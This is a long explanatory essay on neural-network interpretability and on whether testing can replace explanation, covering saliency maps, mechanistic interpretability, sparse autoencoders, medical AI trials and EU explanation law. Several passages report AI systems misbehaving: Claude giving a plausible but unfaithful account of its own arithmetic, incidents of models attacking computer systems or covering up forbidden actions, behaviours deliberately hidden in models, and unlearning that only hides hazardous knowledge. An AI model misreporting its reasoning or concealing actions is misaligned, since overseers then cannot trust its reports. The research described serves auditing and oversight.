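In the 2025 essay, Rudin accepts that enormous neural networks dominate work on images and language, and attributes this to the low noise in such problems. A photograph of a chair, for example, always contains a chair. With so little noise, a more complicated model can keep improving while simple ones fall behind.

Breiman's own measurements allow a rough check. He compared single CART trees with forests on ten sets of data, including these:

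| Task | Error of a single tree | Error of a forest |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Types of glass | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Printed letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |

The forest gained almost nothing on the diabetes data, which are noisy, but removed well over half of the errors on letters and digits, which have clear right answers. Rudin would expect both results. The glass data fit her view less well, because the forest gained eight points there even though it was still wrong more than a fifth of the time. Rudin could answer that a better tree than CART's might have closed the gap.

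Large language models are harder to fit into this account. Predicting the next word is a very noisy task by Rudin's definition, since the same opening can continue in many ways, yet huge networks are far better at it than any model a person could read. The other condition must therefore fail, meaning that no simple function comes close to what these networks compute. The test on Google's Gemma 3 models supports this, since the largest model still needed hundreds of thousands of active units for each token. The test only removed units from existing networks, so it can't rule out a compact model of a completely different kind, but nobody has found one.

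Neural networks have also started to do better on ordinary tables. In January 2025, Noah Hollmann and colleagues published TabPFN in *Nature*, a network trained on millions of artificial tables that can make predictions for a new table in seconds. On tables with up to 10,000 rows it scored 0.939 on average, compared with 0.752 for CatBoost, a leading program for boosted trees. The scale exaggerates the difference, because it gives the best method on each table a 1 and the worst a 0, however close they were. Rudin wrote later that year that neural networks "haven't made a dent" in many noisy problems because they can't. Even so, after TabPFN, anyone claiming that a readable model loses no accuracy has to check this again on their own data, against the best current network.

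Some researchers try to avoid the problem by making only the last step readable. In a concept bottleneck model, a network first scores the input for named concepts, such as "has wings" or "has a long beak", and a weighted sum of the scores then gives the answer. In 2023 Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues built one for the ImageNet photographs, and it was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 76.1% for an ordinary network of the same type. In 2025 Chung-En Sun and colleagues applied the idea to language models and reported that their models roughly matched ordinary ones at classifying texts. A user can see that "has a long beak" decided the answer, and can change its weight, as a doctor could with asthma. But the score for "has a long beak" still comes from millions of weights that nobody has read, and the network may be responding to something else that often appears in the same photographs.

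## Reading what deep networks have learned, 2013 to 2026

If a network's "long beak" score really depends on the beak, it should change when someone alters the beak and stay much the same when someone alters the sky. In 2013 Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman of Oxford turned this idea into a picture. For each pixel of a photograph, they worked out how fast an output score changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter. This rate is the gradient of the score with respect to the pixel:

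∂(score) / ∂(pixel)

Backpropagation computes the gradient for every pixel at once, just as it does for every weight during training. Colouring each pixel by the size of its gradient produces a heat map, also called a saliency map.

A gradient describes the effect of a small change, which may not be what a person means by a reason. In the alarm network with sigmoid hidden units, if only sensor A fires, the sum at the output unit is 3.2 and the alarm sounds. If A had been silent, the sum would have been −3.6, so A's firing is the reason for the alarm. But the gradient is −0.27 for both sensors, because a slightly stronger signal from either one would move the input towards the case where both fire, making the alarm a little less likely. A heat map of this network would always colour A and B the same, because the network uses only the total of their signals.

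### Heat maps of a scrambled network

Researchers invented many variants to get cleaner maps. One, guided backpropagation, discards negative values as it works back through the layers. It produces a sharp outline of the object in the photograph, and this outline looks like a good explanation.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised a way to test saliency maps without relying on how they look. Whatever a network has learned is in its weights, so a map that explains the network should change when the weights do. The gradient of *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, for example, is the pair of weights. They replaced a trained image network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the new map with the original at each stage. They also randomised single layers while keeping the rest, and trained networks on images with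 shuffled labels, so the networks could learn nothing general about what the pictures show.

The plain gradient maps changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation maps stayed similar even when every layer was random. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, names a second method that failed, Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided map by a coarser one. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes both methods as "essentially edge detectors". The outline of the bird comes from the photograph and would look much the same if the network had never been trained on birds.

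Passing this test is only a minimum requirement. Plain gradients pass it, although they can't show which sensor set off the alarm. Even a faithful heat map shows only where the important pixels are, not what the network does with them. A bright patch over the beak could mean the network measures the beak's length, colour or contrast with the sky.

### A network that adds by turning round a circle

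Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a trained network's internal parts to find the algorithm they carry out. Its most complete success involves a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a network that had learned to add modulo 113. Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 passes the top once and gives 37.

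The network was a transformer, the design behind today's language models. In a transformer, attention layers copy information from one position in the text to another, and layers of ordinary hidden units process the result. This one had a single attention layer and 512 hidden units. Each number from 0 to 112 had its own input, so the inputs did not indicate that 38 comes after 37.

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the rest, because it had memorised the answers. It learned to do nearly all the other sums only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this late success grokking.

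The network had found a general method, which treats adding as turning round a circle:

1. It turns each number into an angle. For a frequency *k*, the number *a* becomes the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the network represents the angle by its cosine and sine.
2. It combines the two angles, using the identities cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
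3. For every possible answer *c*, it computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). This is largest when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, as it is when *c* is the right answer.
4. It adds up the results for several frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

Passing 113 needs no special treatment, because going past the top of a circle brings you back to the start.

The fourth step is necessary because a single frequency hardly separates the right answer from some wrong ones. The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With *k* = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, since 8 × 14 = 112 is nearly a full turn. With *k* = 35, the same answer scores −0.990. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer totals 5 and the wrong one totals 1.4.

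Nobody had programmed any trigonometry into the network, so the description needed strong evidence. Some came from measurements of the network's parts. The first identity requires the two products to have equal and opposite multipliers, and for frequency 14 Nanda and colleagues measured 44.6 and −43.6. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a formula that used only one frequency.

The stronger evidence came from changing the network. If the explanation is right, the output should depend on only ten quantities that the hidden units compute together, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies.

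| Change | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10^−7 |
| Replace the 433 hidden units with their formulas | 2.5 × 10^−7 |
| Keep only the ten quantities | 1.2 × 10^−7 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the output scores | 0.7 × 10^−7 |
| Remove the ten quantities and keep everything else | 5.27 |

Giving each of the 113 answers equal probability would produce a loss of 4.73, so without the ten quantities the network did worse than guessing. With only those ten, it did slightly better than the unmodified network. Nanda and colleagues therefore showed much more than the researchers who extracted rules in the 1990s could. The earlier rules often gave the same answers as the network, but Nanda and colleagues put their formulas inside the network and it kept working.

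Knowing the mechanism also let them see what had happened during training. The five frequencies began to take over after about 1,400 passes and had mostly done so by 9,400. Accuracy on new sums was still poor at that point, so the test results alone would have shown no progress for thousands of passes. Accuracy improved suddenly afterwards, as a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

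This is a good answer to Minsky's complaint, at least for one network. Its vector of coefficients is no longer opaque, and people can think about what it does. But Nanda and colleagues warn that the analysis took a lot of manual work and larger models contain many more mechanisms. The result also doesn't cover every network that learns modular addition. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention can learn it by methods that don't use these identities.

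Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime looked opaque because researchers were describing them in the wrong terms. The researchers found a mixture of nearly all frequencies, which suggested a less understandable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that they had chosen the wrong kind of wave. On a clock with 113 hours, every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3, and multiplying powers of 3 means adding their exponents: 9 × 27 = 3² × 3³ = 3⁵. If one arranges the numbers by exponent instead of by size, a few clear frequencies appear in the weights. The network multiplies by adding exponents around a circle.

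### More concepts than units

Nobody knows in advance the right terms for explaining a large language model. Single hidden units, which interpretability researchers usually call neurons, were the obvious place to start, but by 2023 they looked unpromising. In a study published that October, Anthropic wrote that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding. As Cammarata recounts, the study scored a small model's neurons on a scale up to 14 for how well a person could interpret them. The median score was 0, which meant the rater couldn't come up with any hypothesis. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable, by its most generous measure.

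The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across several neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with five concepts stored in two neurons. If the activities of the two neurons are the coordinates of a point on a sheet of paper, the concepts are five arrows from the centre, 72° apart. A later layer detects a concept by measuring how far the point lies along that concept's arrow.

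Suppose "apple" lies between "dog" and "heart". When only "apple" is present, it reads 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the other two concepts read −0.81, so a cut-off of 0.5 correctly identifies "apple". But if only "dog" and "heart" are present, they read 0.19 each and "apple" reads 0.62, so the network would wrongly detect only "apple". The scheme works as long as few concepts occur at once, which is usually true of text. To study the effect, Anthropic's team trained a small network that had to store 400 features with only 30 neurons.

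In a network like this, reading one neuron is like reading *u* in the scrambled alarm network, because its value mixes several things. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to separate them. It is a second network, trained to reproduce the activity *x* of one layer of the first. In between, it has to express *x* as a sum of features chosen from a much longer list than there are neurons. Its training minimises

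‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ · Σ|*f*ᵢ|

where *x̂* is the reproduction and *f*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i*. The first term penalises errors in the reproduction, and the second penalises features for being active, so that only a few are active at a time. Nobody names the features beforehand. Researchers read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and then label it.

Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* reported that a layer of 512 neurons had yielded more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. In 2024 the company extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers forced it to be very active, the model generated text identifying itself as the bridge. This experiment is stronger evidence for the feature's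 label than a list of passages that activate it.

But a sparse autoencoder is also an after-the-fact explanation, with the familiar problem of fidelity. If researchers replace *x* with the reproduction *x̂* in the language model, the model's predictions get worse. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that using a leading autoencoder at just one layer usually made a model no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Nanda replied that it is hard to convert losses into computing power this way, and thought autoencoders could still be useful. Raising λ leaves fewer features to read but increases the errors in *x̂*.

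### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A list of active features shows what a model is representing, but not how it gets from a question to an answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing the steps, which it calls attribution graphs. It works like this:

1. Train a large set of features to replace the hidden units in all layers. Each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Unlike the features of a sparse autoencoder, these carry out a step of the computation: they predict what a layer will produce from what goes into it. For the model Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic trained 30 million of them.
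2. Run the model on one prompt. Copy its attention patterns, and add a correction wherever the features get something wrong, so that the replacement produces exactly the same output on this prompt.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. With the attention patterns fixed, this is a simple multiplication of the first feature's strength by the weight between them.
4. Remove the features and connections that hardly affect the answer, then group similar features and label the groups by hand.
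5. Go back to the original model, suppress a group of features, and check that the answer changes as the graph implies.

In one of the clearest examples, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes two parallel paths that a model uses to add 36 and 59. One path works with approximate sizes, combining "about 36" with "about 60" to get a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits. Its features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for a sum ending in 5, which is clock arithmetic again, with ten hours. Neither path gives the answer alone, but together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

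The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active on texts with no written sum. In one, the model was predicting the year in a journal citation, which it could work out from the volume number.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, write the 5, carry the 1 and then add the tens. This method is correct and the explanation is plausible, but it is not faithful, because the graph contains no such steps. The researchers could not have discovered this from Claude's answer or explanation alone. According to Anthropic, the model learned to describe addition from people's written explanations, but had to learn separately how to add.

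The paper reports that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and the published cases are successes. The company's summary, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, adds that interpreting a graph takes a few hours, even for a prompt of only tens of words. The graphs are also incomplete, because they take the attention patterns as given and use the corrections from the second step to stand for whatever the features missed. Without these corrections, the replacement for a smaller model chose the same next token as the original only about half the time.

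### Two research teams change course

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders helped with a practical task, recognising when a user's request has a harmful purpose. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025) compares autoencoder features with a linear probe, which is logistic regression applied directly to a layer's activity.

The probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of request not in its training data. The best single autoencoder feature did much worse. A combination of about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly less well than the probe on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The team decided to give autoencoders lower priority.

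This was a fair test of autoencoders as detectors, but it favoured the probe because the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. An autoencoder might reveal a concept that nobody had thought of, which a probe can't do because it finds only what someone has trained it to find. Still, autoencoders did worse in this practical comparison, even though many interpretability researchers had spent the previous two years improving them.

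In December 2025 the same team went further, announcing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems where it could measure progress directly. The first author listed was Neel Nanda, who had reverse-engineered the modular addition network. Anthropic made a similar shift a year later. Lindsey said one reason was the need to investigate incidents in which AI models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

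### Back to single neurons

While these teams were changing course, other researchers returned to single neurons and found them less confusing than they had seemed in 2023. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computations about as concisely as autoencoder features do. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects, an ability that Chomsky had shown no Markov chain could have.

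In October, Cammarata challenged the evidence for superposition itself. Much of it came from InceptionV1, an image network. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah had found a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons that later layers could recover. Cammarata reexamined the circuit and found that no later layer reads that combination. It was the only such circuit the pair had published, and Cammarata doesn't know of another.

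Hardly any neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 had been interpretable. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same images, but with design changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions stood for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, individual neurons in the small versions should have responded to unrelated things.

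Many neurons in language models still respond to an odd assortment of things, but Cammarata argues that the assortment reflects how the neuron developed during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think its responses to "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated.

Cammarata's 90% estimate comes from preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B. About another 7% of the neuron responses had two related jobs rather than one, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. These shares depend heavily on judgement. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories about other voyages, and an auditor has to decide whether that is a second job. Cammarata acknowledges this and calls the essay a working hypothesis. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to check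 the 90%.

A description of a neuron is worth more if it predicts something. In the companion paper, Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons in another Qwen model and write a short description of each. They then gave only the description to a second model and set it several tasks:

- It had to pick out passages that activate the neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
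- It had to predict the neuron's activity word by word. The researchers switched the neuron off and substituted the predictions, which repaired 73% of the damage that any such substitution could repair.
- It had to write new text to activate the neuron, and produced stronger responses than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is the least impressive of these results, because a neuron for Colorado rarely fires on random text and even a vague description would do well. A label that merely sounds right is less likely to pass the other two tasks. But the descriptions are most accurate when a neuron's activation is extreme, roughly in the top or bottom 3% of its range, and less reliable for weaker responses.

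Shone and Dunlap started instead from each neuron's output. A neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal state, scaled by how active the neuron is, and they asked which words that list makes more likely. They used the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) had introduced in July in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It uses gradients, as heat maps do, but averages them over many positions in text to estimate how a change in a middle layer affects the words the model is about to produce. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions contribute very noisy gradients, and built a version that mostly discards them.

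The neuron that promotes "John" for both a Gospel and a piece of password-cracking software shows why this approach helps. An automated description of what activates that neuron didn't mention the name. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' contributions to other layers and found that the contributions kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts were more spread out, and making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of the neurons involved represented something related to the fact. A person can therefore often read how the model recalls a fact, but can't easily remove the fact by changing one part.

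Some of the tidiness may come from how the tested models are built. The model that Tigges and colleagues studied is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of neurons. In two other models of this type, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering program instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent neatness came from sorting the tokens in advance. The model Tigges and colleagues studied also looks less sparse when one counts the block that is always on, which they had left alone. By their rule, the model then keeps about 18% of its active neurons on each token, compared with about 8% for the routed blocks alone.

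Single neurons have already been somewhat useful in safety work. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons chosen by their descriptions detect harmful text better than keyword searches do, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. DeepMind got much the same result with autoencoders. However, neurons were about as effective as trained methods at changing a model's behaviour, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had deliberately hidden in a model. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it, so testing such a model only by asking it questions could wrongly suggest that the knowledge was gone.

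## Whether tests can replace explanations, 2016 to 2026

Most people who rely on a neural network judge it by its results and will never read a description of one of its neurons. Some researchers think this is reasonable, because a system that has done well in enough realistic tests needs no explanation, and insisting on one could do harm by keeping people from using the better system.

### Gut feelings and made-up stories

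Geoffrey Hinton made this argument in December 2018, at a conference in Montreal on adopting AI responsibly. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* recounts that Hinton said he was no expert on social policy but did know enough to comment on whether regulators should insist on explanations, which he thought would be a "complete disaster". People can't explain how they do most things, he said. A manager who hires somebody relies partly on gut feelings, and has to make up a story if asked to explain the decision. He said networks have the same problem, because if there were simple rules for spotting a pedestrian in a picture, programmers would have written them long ago. Hinton wanted regulators to run experiments instead, to see whether a system is biased or kills fewer people than a human would.

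In 2020 he described a cancer patient choosing between an AI surgeon that cures 90% of patients but can't explain itself and a human surgeon who cures 80%. He asked whether the AI surgeon should be illegal.

Some evidence supports his view of people. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust* cites a study of medical students in which half relied on intuitive thinking when making a diagnosis. Peter Norvig, then Google's research chief, made a similar point, reported in Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'*. He said that people decide first and produce an explanation when someone asks, and that the explanation may not be the true one. He suggested that AI might come to work the same way, with one system trained to give answers and another to explain them.

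*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* replies that an explanation doesn't have to come from whoever made the decision. We know a lot about the habits and social norms that shape what people do, so an outsider can often explain a manager's choice even when the manager can't. This is a fair answer to Hinton, but it also supports his position a little. If an outsider's explanation is good enough for people's decisions, it should be good enough for a network's, and outsiders can experiment on a network far more freely. An employer can give a network the same job application a thousand times with only the name changed, whereas a manager would notice the repetition.

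### Aspirin, lithium and beta-carotene

In 2019, Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made a more careful version of the argument using examples from medicine. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) quotes the main ones. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it works, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although it is still uncertain why it works. London argued that if doctors were justified in using these drugs, they can also be justified in using a reliable network that nobody understands.

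London added that medical theories have a poor record. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for decades because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that it didn't. Researchers expected high doses of beta-carotene to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped a trial early because people taking it were getting cancer and dying more often. London therefore thought that a blanket preference for simpler, less accurate models was a "lethal prejudice". He wanted regulators to treat a network like a drug, approving it for particular uses after trials against the best existing care and monitoring it afterwards.

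The later history of aspirin supports both sides. In 1971 John Vane showed that aspirin blocks the production of prostaglandins, which contribute to pain but also protect the lining of the stomach. This explained why aspirin can cause ulcers, and helped companies design painkillers that were easier on the stomach. Vioxx was one of these, but its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks.

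The comparison with drugs is weakest where conditions vary. Every aspirin tablet contains the same molecule, and human bodies are fairly similar. But a network's accuracy can change when a hospital buys a new scanner, and its developer may replace the network within months, so old trial results may no longer apply.

### A forecast the weather will mark

Hurricane forecasting shows how well testing can work. The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025, and in 2026 it added one from Google DeepMind to some of the model blends that guide its forecasts of storms' paths and strength. Traditional models solve the equations of moving air and heat on a supercomputer, while DeepMind's model learned its patterns from data. According to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, the DeepMind model's three-day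 forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

In October 2026, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana. From the start, DeepMind's model predicted landfall in the western Florida Panhandle, and the storm came ashore there, near Destin. In *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry calls DeepMind's model by far the best-performing computer model that forecasters have ever seen.

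Forecasters didn't need to know how the model works to find this out. They make new forecasts several times a day during a storm, and within days they know how far off each one was. The forecast also doesn't change where a hurricane goes, so the record is a much better guide than the hospital records in the pneumonia study, where doctors' decisions had changed who survived.

Specialists at the centre still make the final forecast, using live data from aircraft and satellites to decide which models best fit a particular storm. Dan Brown, who runs the centre's operations, told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" their predictions from one run to the next. The specialists can compare DeepMind's forecast with several others, including physics-based ones, which gives them some protection if the model fails in a new way.

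### 304 hard cases

Medical diagnosis is harder to test. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for a system called MAI-DxO, also published in *Science*. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes how it works. The system first selects questions about the patient's history and relevant findings from the physical examination. It then orders tests, evaluates the results and orders more if necessary, revising its hypotheses throughout. A coordinating program organises this work among a simulated panel of experts.

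The researchers tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and on a second set of more typical emergency cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with reference materials | Physicians without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%. With 304 cases, chance could shift the 83% by about four points either way, which is too little to explain the gap. A patient with a baffling illness who had to choose between this system and a generalist working alone would have good reason to choose the system, even if no one could interpret its weights.

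But the comparison didn't include teams of specialists, who would normally see such patients. The cases all came from a journal that picks puzzling illnesses, so they can't show how often the system would suspect a rare disease in someone with an ordinary cough. Because the patients were simulated, no one's health depended on the answers. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will use the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors. This is closer to what London asked for, although agreement with doctors wouldn't establish that the system improves patients' health.

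### What passing a test leaves open

Even a perfect score doesn't rule out dangerous errors. If a system's true rate of dangerous errors is *p*, its chance of passing *n* independent tests without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so testers can be reasonably confident only that the rate is below 3/*n*. After 304 flawless cases, the true rate could still be almost 1%. Showing that it is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 flawless cases.

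The calculation also assumes that future cases resemble the tests. ALVINN steered well for four miles of grassy roadside, then failed when it reached a bridge. In the pneumonia study, testing on more patients from the same hospitals would only have confirmed the asthma rule.

London's answer to the pneumonia example was that the mistake would be to use the network to decide who could safely stay at home without first testing it on that question. I think he is right. But a proper test would have meant sending some patients home on the network's advice, and the researchers could have protected the asthmatics among them only if they already suspected the problem. They discovered it without risking anyone's life because it appeared as a readable rule in another model.

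High average accuracy is also not much use to someone who wants to challenge one decision. Suppose a lender's system is right about 95% of applicants, but a clerk has put a stranger's unpaid loan into Maria's file. The system refuses her, and no test of the system would show anything wrong, because its output is reasonable for the data it received. If the lender has to give "unpaid loan" as a reason, she can show that the loan isn't hers. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 gives applicants a right to reasons. According to *Towards algorithm auditing*, companies such as FICO comply by listing the reasons, generally no more than four.

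A separate concern, described in Hatherley's *Data over dialogue* (2025), is that opacity could make it difficult to decide who is morally or legally responsible when a patient is harmed. The law can deal with part of this without explanations. A new European directive on product liability, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software and allows a court to presume that a product was defective if a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the injured person to prove one. But people want more than compensation. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* suggests that medicine also involves relations between people, and that a black box can't offer reasons in the relevant sense because nobody can follow or evaluate its deliberations. If a doctor can only tell a patient that the system is usually right, the patient still has no reason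 for this particular treatment.

These objections are weaker when a person makes the final decision. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation.

### When the doctor and the system disagree

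Keeping a doctor in charge only helps if the doctor can tell when to overrule the system. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes this as the reconciliation problem, in which a doctor who can't see a system's reasoning has no rational way to settle a disagreement with it.

A rough calculation shows how much explanations could improve accuracy. Suppose a system gets a yes-or-no diagnosis right 90% of the time, a doctor gets it right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The system is right and the doctor wrong in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of cases, and the reverse happens in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. They therefore disagree on 26% of patients, and the system is right about 69% of those. Without further information, the doctor should always defer to the system, and the pair will be right 90% of the time, no better than the system alone. If explanations always revealed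 who was right, the pair could be right 98% of the time.

Hatherley argues that patients might do better with a readable model than with a more accurate black box, if doctors make better use of the readable one. London's phrase "lethal prejudice" would then describe the preference for the black box instead. Researchers can measure whether explanations help people catch errors, and the results so far are disappointing.

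Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published the best-known experiments in 2021. They asked 3,800 people in total to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple linear model. Some people saw the model's weights and others saw only its output, and the model used either two facts about each apartment or eight. People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were best at predicting its estimates. They didn't follow those estimates any more closely, however, and people who could see the weights were worse at noticing large mistakes, such as a price that was far too high for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected information overload, because studying the weights left people less attention for the apartment's unusual features. When a message pointed out those features, seeing the weights no longer made people worse at correcting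 the price.

These participants were members of the public recruited online, and the model was one that Rudin would call interpretable. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital clinicians, who had to decide why patients were having trouble breathing. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Each then got advice on some patients from a reasonably good AI model, and on others from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps.

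| Advice | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Good model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Some of the biased model's heat maps highlighted parts of the X-ray irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have been a warning. But the heat maps reduced the damage by only about two points, a difference that chance could easily explain.

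In a 2025 study with a better result, Tirtha Chanda and colleagues asked 76 dermatologists to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 16 images. Their system marked the relevant area and described it in terms dermatologists use. The dermatologists were 2.8 percentage points more accurate with this system than with an AI that gave only its diagnosis. The gain is small, but Michie would have expected it from an explanation built from concepts the user already has. Dermatologists can also check such an explanation by looking at the mole.

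*Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* summarises earlier research which found that explanations help mainly when they let people verify an answer, and that they can increase confidence without making judgements more accurate. In 2025 Zahra Atf and Peter Lewis combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive link between explanations and trust. A year earlier, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues analysed 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, and adding explanations made no significant difference.

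More trust is only good if the system deserves it, which is one reason Boris Babic and colleagues, in a 2021 article in *Science*, opposed a general requirement for explanations. As HealthExec reported, they thought the idea "both overstates the benefits and undercounts the drawbacks".

The experiments mostly concern people who use a system's advice, and many of the explanations tested were crude. The results don't show that explanations are useless to engineers looking for a fault, or to Maria, who knows better than the lender which loans are hers.

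### What European law requires

European law has moved towards giving people like Maria an explanation. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. When a contract or consent permits such a decision, the person can ask for a human to step in and can contest the result. The regulation also entitles people to meaningful information about the "logic involved". A non-binding introductory passage mentions an explanation of the decision reached, so scholars disagreed for years about whether a right to an explanation existed. *Justifiability and AI* cites Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles among those who argued that it did.

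The Court of Justice largely settled this on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract for about ten euros a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. She wanted to know why, and Dun & Bradstreet said its method was a trade secret.

The Court ruled that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Telling her how far different data about her would have changed the result might be enough. If a company claims that something is a trade secret, it has to show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on each side.

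A lender could meet part of this standard without understanding its network. It can rerun the network with a higher income or without the unpaid loan and report what changes. That answer is reliable because it comes from the network itself. The words "actually applied" are harder to satisfy because they require an explanation that is faithful, not just plausible. A decision tree that imitates the network but gives a different answer in one case out of seven would be hard to defend.

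Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR misses, because it applies even when a person made the final decision using a system's output. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must think it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. As Berkouk and colleagues explain, that person can then demand a clear explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The wording does not require an account of the network's internal workings.

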